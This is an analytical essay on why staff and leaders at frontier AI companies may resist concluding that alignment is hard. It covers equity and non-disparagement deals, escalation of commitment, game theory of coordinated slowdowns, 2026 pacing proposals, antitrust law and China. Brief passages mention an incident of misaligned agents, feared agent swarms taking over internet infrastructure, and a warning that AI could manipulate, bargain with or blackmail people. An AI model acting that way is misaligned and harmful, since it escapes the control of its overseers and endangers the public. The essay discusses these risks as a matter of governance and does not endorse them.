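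Sam Altman apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents containing such terms bore his signature and those of other senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and stop enforcing it, as NBC Los Angeles reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that this freed most former employees, but not those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

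At least one person had refused to sign while the threat was in force. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* reports that he agreed to no new restrictions on what he could say. He estimated that the shares he was giving up were at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew the threat, so he kept them.

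Anthropic had a milder version of the same practice. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred departing employees from criticising the company, and said it would not enforce those terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. It doesn't seem to have threatened vested shares.

These agreements punished people for speaking. Someone could sign one without changing their mind, but the agreements limited what everyone else could learn. The people most likely to resign over safety are those who have seen something that worries them, and the agreements applied to them. Colleagues who stayed and outsiders trying to judge the company therefore missed some of the criticism. Nobody knows how much they missed, because the agreements were secret.

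### Leaving before the shares vest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. In posts that more than 100 million people saw, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and its shares begin to vest after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he would therefore gain nothing if Anthropic's valuation rose, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

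He attacked both companies, and the slowdown he wanted would probably reduce the value of the OpenAI shares too, which weakens any criticism based on them. He also didn't accuse Anthropic of compromising safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which would have been the most damaging charge. He said he had not seen it do so, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future. According to the Greek news site Reporter, which drew on The Wall Street Journal, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

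Coxon's case shows that someone can leave over these fears and give up a large sum to do it, though it doesn't show a company distorting its evidence. His earlier career shows that a person can also keep working in the field long after the fears begin. He had worried about superhuman AI since his schooldays when he joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend tried to persuade him to move to something less dangerous, but he stayed, assuming that governments would slow things down if they ever had to.

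Few of his colleagues have followed him. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said very few people leave Anthropic and that they understand what leaving would cost. But people also stay in jobs they like and believe in, so low turnover is weak evidence about the effect of shares. A better test would be whether people who resign over safety tend to do so just after a vesting date. Mills presumes that the Google researchers who resigned over safety had already vested, but nobody seems to have counted how many such resignations follow a vesting date.

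### Does giving the money away help?

Many people at Anthropic don't intend to keep most of their wealth. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. By that figure, they own about $20 billion each on average and would keep about $4 billion. Anthropic also matches employees' pledges, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* explains. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company will give three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

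Pledging shares reduces what a person stands to gain. A founder who keeps a fifth of their shares keeps a fifth of the gain when the price rises. But donors also care about their gifts, and a gift of shares does more good when the shares are worth more. The matching scheme increases this effect. Suppose an early employee has 100 vested shares and pledges 50. Anthropic adds 150, so charities will get 200 and the employee will keep 50. A $10 fall in the share price would have cost the employee $1,000 before the pledge, and now costs the employee $500 and the charities $2,000.

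To someone who takes charity seriously, that second loss may feel worse than losing a house. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares who pledged half of them would send $20 million to charity, which would save about 4,000 lives by that estimate. If the share price fell as far as the no-growth calculation above implies, the gift would save about 500. The thought of 3,500 deaths is much harder to dismiss than worry about one's own wealth, which a person can reject as greed.

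If advanced AI could kill everyone, no gift to charity is worth building it, so a sincerely altruistic donor who accepted the strong conclusion should be willing to give up the money. But the donor has to accept the conclusion first, and wanting the gift to be large could affect how closely he or she looks at the evidence.

The pressure would end if donors handed over their shares and the charities sold them immediately. Some staff donated shares in August, and Anthropic spent $2 billion matching their donations. But many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Anthropic's own charitable fund is tied even more closely to the share price, because it owns 5% of the company and may receive another two percentage points whenever the valuation rises by more than half of the listing price.

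TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Outside researchers who might tell Anthropic that alignment is hard could then have budgets that depend on its share price.

### The "race to the top"

Money can't be the whole explanation, because many of these people could have earned plenty elsewhere and chose Anthropic for its purpose. Amodei explains the theory behind that purpose in his November 2026 essay, arguing that the risk from AI depends on how people build it and isn't a fixed probability like the roll of a die. In his view, a company that builds it carefully can publish its safety methods for others to use, attract the best people with its responsible practices, and help the public judge the risks. Rivals then have to match it. He calls this the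 "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Hiring is Amodei's main example of how one company can influence others. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence over the rest, but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

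On this theory, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic does some harm by speeding AI up and accepts it for the sake of the company's good influence. If the strong conclusion is right and no available method can align the coming systems, the harm remains but most of the good is lost, because even the most careful company is using methods that will fail, and its rivals gain little by copying them. The researcher would have spent years bringing a disaster closer. An alignment researcher would have less to regret, but would still learn that the methods they had spent a career on don't work on the systems that matter most.

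Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued with Anthropic employees about this for years. He writes in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* that if alignment is hard enough in certain ways, the company's strategy makes no sense. He thought even a 15% chance that alignment would need a pause of ten years or more should make racing look crazy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that 15% would matter, but his own estimate was about 5%, and later 2% to 5%. Arnold thought there was at least a 60% chance that aligning superhuman AI is really hard.

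Arnold suspects that Anthropic's staff have biased reasons for their low estimates. Hatfield-Dodds' estimate is conveniently below the level at which he would have to rethink his job. But someone who honestly believed 5% would be much more likely to take that job, so the estimate could just as easily have led him to the job as resulted from it. Arnold also concedes that making a decisive case against them was harder than he expected.

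The same puzzle arises with Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei "has to take this position" that good practice can make the risk acceptably small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The logic is right, but the claim is weaker as an account of Amodei's motives, because he says he reached this view over several years before he founded the company. Still, a view reached honestly can become hard to give up once a person has built a company on it.

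People can admit that their work was a mistake and keep their reputation. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He remained one of the most respected people in the field and won a Nobel Prize the next year. But he was 75 and about to retire, so he didn't have to find another career. Anthropic's staff could find such an admission easier because the company promised in 2023 to sound the alarm, so an employee who showed that alignment was hopeless could say that this was part of the job.

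### Escalation of commitment

The longer people have worked on a project, the more they may want to see it through. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for cases where people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for what has already gone into it.

Barry Staw showed the effect in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a finance executive. Half chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the rest read that another executive had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division between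 $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

Spending more on a struggling division can be sensible, since it may need the money most, but the students who had only inherited the choice had the same reason to spend more and didn't. The study's obvious weakness is that the students were playing with imaginary money and had nothing to lose.

In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for the effect in 132 Californian banks over nine years. When a borrower looks unlikely to repay, a bank is supposed to set money aside for the loss and eventually write the loan off. A manager who approved the loan may prefer to wait and hope it is repaid. If so, banks should recognize bad loans faster when their managers change. The researchers found that banks set aside more money and wrote off more loans after senior managers left, but changes on the board of directors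 had no such effect.

The newcomers may also have been candid out of self-interest. A new manager can blame old losses on a predecessor, and recognising them early makes the manager's later results look better. Whatever the motive, people who had not made the loans recognised the losses sooner.

In *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), Jerry Ross and Staw examined a harder case, the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. Their detailed history of a single project can suggest causes but can't test them as an experiment would. In the 1960s the local electricity company expected to build the plant for about $75 million. By 1989 it had spent more than $5 billion and finished the plant, but never ran it commercially. Local government had refused to take part in plans for evacuating the area after an accident.

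Ross and Staw found that the reasons for continuing the Shoreham project changed over the years. At first, forecasts made the plant look like a good investment. As costs grew, the managers had their reputations to defend. By the end, the company had put so much money into the plant that abandoning it could have meant bankruptcy. A new chief executive arrived in 1984, but the project continued for another five years, until New York State agreed to take over the plant and let the company recover much of its loss by charging customers more.

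A bank has thousands of loans, so a new manager can write off the bad ones without endangering the bank. Shoreham's new chief executive couldn't write off the plant without risking the whole company. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like Shoreham, since they have little to sell apart from their models and owe huge sums for computers. A new chief executive at either would have no past decisions to defend, but would inherit the computing contracts and probably receive a large grant of shares.

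The AI companies' situation also differs from these studies, in which the students and bankers could see that their choices had gone wrong. Anthropic's sales have grown enormously, and people disagree about what the evidence on alignment means. Escalation could make its leaders slower to see a failure, but that isn't evidence that a failure exists.

### Sunk costs and sound reasons

Continuing a project after spending a lot on it can be the right decision. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a model and needs $2 billion more to finish it. If the finished model would bring in $3 billion, the company should finish it, even though it will lose $9 billion overall. If the model would bring in only $1 billion, the company should stop. The first $10 billion is gone in both cases, and letting it affect the decision is the sunk-cost error.

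But past work can leave behind useful things, such as skilled people, good tools and half-finished research. Anthropic's staff may be better placed than almost anyone else to work on alignment, which is a sound reason to keep working on it, but it doesn't follow that they should keep building more capable models. Anthropic's computing bills are mostly fixed, so training another model adds less to its costs than the full price suggests. But the company can still avoid the danger that another model would add.

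It is hard for people inside a company to tell whether they are continuing because they are well placed to finish or because they feel they have come too far to stop. One test is to ask what a newcomer would do with the same people, equipment and evidence. Andrew Grove of the chipmaker Intel described using it in 1985, when the company was losing money on memory chips, its original business. He asked his colleague Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do. Moore said the newcomer would get out of memory, and Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves. Intel left the memory business and prospered. But it had another business to move into, making processors, and an AI company that accepted the strong conclusion might not.

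Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five have joined since 2024 and bear little responsibility for its strategy. Its founders and earliest employees have the most to defend, and they also tend to own the most shares and have the most influence.

### Who joins and who leaves

The filtering that may leave only optimistic companies at the frontier can also happen among their staff. Suppose 300 of 1,000 talented researchers believe the strong conclusion, and one in ten of them would work at a frontier company, compared with half of the other 700. The company would then have 30 believers among 380 staff, or 8%, down from 30% in the original group. If half of the remaining believers and a tenth of everyone else left each year, believers would make up less than 3% of the staff after two years, even though nobody had changed their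 mind.

The numbers are invented, but people do sort themselves in this way. In an online discussion, one OpenAI employee wrote that many people who fear AI will cause human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left within days of each other in May 2024. Fortune (2024) observed that OpenAI's newer staff often came from product, sales and marketing, while its earlier employees had come from AI research and safety. A salesperson who joined last year may never have thought the job would save the world. The strong conclusion would then threaten their salary and shares, but not their sense of purpose.

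Some of the worried people who leave one company join another. Leike went to Anthropic, and Coxon did the same two years later. This probably makes Anthropic's staff more concerned about safety than OpenAI's, and Amodei's account of hiring suggests that he wants this. But people who have given up on the whole approach tend to leave the frontier companies altogether. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the research group METR, and later warned that humanity may not survive the race to build superhuman AI.

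Sorting also affects the critics. People who think alignment is easy rarely take jobs at charities that warn it is hard, and those charities would lose their purpose if it were easy. The average opinion at such a charity is no more neutral than the average at Anthropic. It makes more sense to look at the arguments on each side and pay particular attention to people who change their minds against their own interests.

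The sorting is far from complete. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts, and Axios reported in November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest models can be safely released. A company may still not act on such concerns, even when many of its employees share them.

### Staff would share the danger

The best reason to trust AI company staff on this question may be that they and their families would suffer in any catastrophe. Tobacco executives could choose not to smoke, but AI company staff, like everyone else, could not opt out of a world in which people had lost control of AI. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, thought flying had become safe partly because powerful people travel by air.

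The danger to themselves and their families must have some influence on people at AI companies, and it probably explains why they warn about their own products much more than people in most industries do. But it gives each person less reason to act than one might expect. Suppose a researcher would lose $10 million by resigning, and the resignation would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Even if the researcher valued their family's survival at $1 billion, the benefit to them would be worth only $1,000. A chief executive's decision could change the odds much more, so the shared danger should give people at the top of a company more reason to act than people in the middle.

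Sharing a danger also doesn't ensure that someone sees it. Stockton Rush, the head of the submersible company OceanGate, dismissed repeated warnings about the hull of the Titan and kept diving in it. He and four passengers died in June 2023 when it imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic. Rush had strong reason to want the truth about the hull, but his company depended on the vessel.

AI company staff could also benefit personally if things go well. Amodei writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved into AI because he thought it would find treatments faster. To someone with a sick child, stopping AI development might seem as frightening as continuing it. Anyone who believes that a less careful company would build the same system a few months later may decide that stopping would mean giving up a great deal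 without protecting anyone.

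## How does competition change the cost, and would a joint slowdown lower it?

A frontier company that stops building new models bears all the losses from stopping, but how much safer the world becomes depends largely on its rivals. This is a collective action problem, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), drawing on earlier research, defines as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is better off not cooperating. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

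### Stopping alone and stopping together

Suppose that only two companies, A and B, can build very advanced AI, and that alignment is hard. The chances of catastrophe below are invented.

| | B goes on | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A goes on | 20% | 18% |
| A stops | 18% | 5% |

If A stops alone, it loses its customers, its investors and its place at the frontier, but the risk falls by only 2 points because B still reaches the same systems a little later. If both stop, the risk falls by 15 points. Most of that reduction comes when the second company stops, so if B has already stopped, A can cut the risk by another 13 points by stopping too.

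Whether A stops then depends on how much its leaders value their position. Suppose they value it as highly as a 5-point cut in the risk. If they expect B to go on, they will go on too, because stopping would cut the risk by only 2 points. If they expect B to stop, they will stop. If B's leaders think the same way, the two companies could end up either racing or stopping, depending only on what each expects of the other. A believable promise might be enough to change the outcome.

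Suppose both companies value their position at 14 points. Each would still gain from a joint stop, which is worth 15, but each would also want to break the agreement once the other had stopped, so someone would have to enforce it. The temptation could be even stronger in practice, since a company left alone at the frontier would have the whole market to itself.

### Why look for bad news?

Competition also affects whether a company tries to find out if alignment is hard. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that it is, and could run a large study to settle the question. If alignment turned out not to be hard, A would carry on as before. If it turned out to be hard and A stopped alone, the risk would fall by 2 points, so A can expect the study to cut the risk by 0.6 points (30% of 2). If both companies would act on the result, the expected cut would be 4.5 points (30% of 15) for the same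 study cost.

So a company that expects its rivals to keep developing AI has little reason to study whether alignment is hard. Such research can go undone without anyone suppressing it, because managers have more proposals than computing power and may honestly rank a study low if they can't see how its results would change their decisions.

However, A could also publish the evidence, show it to B or take it to a government. If the evidence was strong enough to persuade B, the study would be worth up to 4.5 points. So a company that says it can't act alone still has a good reason to investigate, provided it is willing to share what it finds.

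### A costly stop as a signal

The main reply is that 2 points may be too low, because people notice when a company gives up billions of dollars. A stop that expensive would be much more convincing than another essay about risk, and it might influence rivals and governments that had ignored warnings. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on this kind of influence.

How much the signal adds depends on the chance that B follows. If that chance is *p*, A's stop cuts the risk by 2 + 13*p* percentage points on average. But a lone stop could raise the risk, for instance if A was the more careful company and its staff and customers moved to B. If a lone stop raised the risk from 20% to 21%, the average reduction from A's stop would be 16*p* − 1 percentage points.

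| Chance that B follows | Benefit if a lone stop cuts the risk to 18% | Benefit if a lone stop raises the risk to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | −1 point |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 5.3 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 8.5 points | 7 points |

If A's leaders value their position at 5 points, they should stop when they see more than about a 23% chance that B will follow, or about 38% if stopping alone would do harm. If they value it at 10 points, the thresholds rise to 62% and 69%. The reply therefore holds when rivals are undecided, and fails when they have made up their minds or when the company values its position very highly.

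Getting several rivals to slow down is harder than getting one to. If four rivals all had to follow, and each had an independent 60% chance of doing so, all four would follow only 13% of the time. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. A government could also bind all of them at once, so a company that hoped to send a signal might do best to aim it at governments.

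### What the companies proposed in 2026

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in July. He modelled it on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and federal regulators supervise. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), companies would submit new frontier models up to 30 days before launch for tests of dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown "if necessary". Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The possible slowdown is part of an answer, but what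 would trigger or end it remains open.

In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He added that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that "broader interventions are required" (The Tribune, *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*).

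Five days later came a plan from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels could, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

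1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

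Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He also made the collective action argument, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Within two days, the heads of the main rivals replied. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He did not promise to admit evaluators to DeepMind. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this commits him to no particular policy.

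On 22 November Pachocki made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on limits that none would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*). OpenAI published years of its own training results to start the discussion, though this revealed its progress to competitors.

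Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, moved from agreements between companies to laws. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also wants safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor.

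Anthropic also took some steps alone, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, apparently the delay it had already mentioned in its prospectus, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before letting it work on future models, except for safety research.

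| Proposal | What the company does alone | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | No new commitment | The standards body, tests before launch and any slowdown |
| Pachocki, September and November | OpenAI publishes training results and says it will hold back scaling as needed | Common limits, and agreement on when to pass them |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Common standards, speed limits and agreements with China |
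| Amodei, November | Anthropic delays training and some releases, and waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next | A wait of 60 to 90 days, government power to block models, and binding safety thresholds |

The year's events offer some support for the idea that companies copy one another's good practices. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators almost at once, and Microsoft published a training score days after OpenAI did. But these steps required companies to give up far less than stopping would. Anthropic's training delay is a better test, but it is too recent to know whether rivals will match it.

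The two waiting periods also give a rough measure of the effect of competition. Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but asks Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. Its beliefs about the danger are presumably the same in both cases, so the fear of falling behind may explain much of the difference. Practical reasons may explain some of it, since Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the framework.

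### How the US and Chinese governments responded

The US and Chinese governments both reacted badly at first to Amodei's September plan. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also reports that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

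On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord on frontier AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

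Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord covers how companies check their models and doesn't limit how fast they build them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Still, Altman has since cited the accord's promise to develop standards as a basis for discussing Pachocki's limits.

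The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would apply to every company in the United States, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying it.

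### Antitrust law

US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. It generally forbids them to restrict output together, because buyers then pay more for less. Courts condemn some agreements automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold as a useful way for AI companies to work together. But a joint pause could also restrict output, which Felstead lists as a legal danger.

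Antitrust law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down, even for the sake of safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, saying that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. Companies that lose antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused, so even a small chance of losing may deter them from such an agreement. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in 2026, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

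In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) adds that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

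Their suspicion fits some proposals better than others. An expensive licence would protect the leaders from newcomers. A cap on how capable a model may be would stop the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a monopoly. A vague exemption could allow either measure.

Several officials think the companies don't need an exemption to discuss safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

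But talking about safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. Antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Those are the agreements that would turn 2 points into 15 in the example. Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Congress could also set the limit, as Amodei now proposes, and the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

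### Can anyone check a limit?

If A suspects that B is secretly training a new model, A again gains 2 points by stopping. Any agreement therefore needs a measurement that both companies accept and someone who can check it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying companies' promises, and Pachocki has suggested what these evaluators might measure.

His measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text straight after pretraining. A model reads a passage it has not seen and assigns a probability to each next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

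L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own computer code. A perfect predictor would score zero, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Assuming the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. A later model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, and began solving mathematics problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

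The measure would have worked badly as a limit in the recent past. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models changed little in pretraining between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all their progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, so a cap set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of it. However, Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, and pretraining has become more important again in 2026.

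Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its own base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test material and used the same tokens. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead. That would remove the token problem but still require a shared test.

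Anthropic has not published its scores. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since the company is in a quiet period until 14 December after selling its shares, and investors could ask why the prospectus left out such a figure. Pachocki's plan has larger gaps. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. He also didn't say who would decide whether developers had reached the milestone.

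### The argument from China

A limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. Amodei opposes a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and he estimates that American frontier labs' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If that estimate is right and Chinese developers kept their present speed, American companies would use up their lead by slowing down alone for 6 to 12 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The rest of that time would have to come from an agreement with China or from slowing its developers. He supports tighter chip controls and stronger protection against companies that copy American models. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

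According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits with China. But he also thinks dangerous swarms could arrive within a year. He would start with narrow agreements, such as testing before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a shared limit on how fast AI improves itself. He considers a full global pause unlikely because neither side could easily verify it.

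The Chinese critique *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026; roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us") responds to Pachocki's September essay by arguing that a country that is behind will never catch up if everyone slows down. An agreement that preserves the American lead therefore offers China little except safety, and Chinese leaders would want it only if they believed in the danger.

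The argument for racing China is also weaker if alignment is hard. A country gains power by building advanced AI first only if it can control the AI. If nobody can align the system, an American company that wins the race causes the disaster before a Chinese company does. Stopping alone might still achieve little, because a Chinese company could build the system later. But the value of winning depends on whether the system can be aligned, so a company can't use that value as a reason to ignore the question.

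### Do joint limits make the conclusion cheaper, or postpone it?

A joint limit would reduce the part of the cost that comes from competition, because no rival bound by it could take customers by continuing development. A company would still have to pay its computing bills during a long pause, but it could agree to one without expecting a competitor to profit.

An agreed trigger could also spare companies from declaring that alignment is hard. Suppose they promised to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until a new monitoring tool passed a stated test. If no tool ever passed, they would stay stopped, as the strong conclusion requires, without any of them having to announce that conclusion. Each would also have more reason to study whether the tool worked, because the answer would affect its rivals as well. But all of them would want the tool to pass, so the agreement would depend heavily on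 who ran the test.

No such limit exists yet, and meanwhile a company can sincerely support a joint slowdown and keep building until the others agree. Huxiu's commentary criticized Pachocki on this point, arguing that someone who says both that his side must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will achieve only the first. The writer had a national interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's September warning. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

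Both companies did delay some training in 2026 without waiting for an agreement, but they acted on the weak conclusion and expected to resume once they had improved their safeguards. Neither has stopped training on its own out of a belief that its methods would fail, and Anthropic has abandoned one promise to pause unilaterally.

A company could show that it was really waiting for others by pledging to train nothing beyond a stated limit if named rivals promised the same. The company would give up almost nothing if they refused. In the two-company example, if A made this pledge, B would gain 15 points by stopping instead of 2, because A would stop too. Companies that want to stop but fear their rivals should find such a pledge attractive, while those that use their rivals as an excuse should prefer to stay vague.

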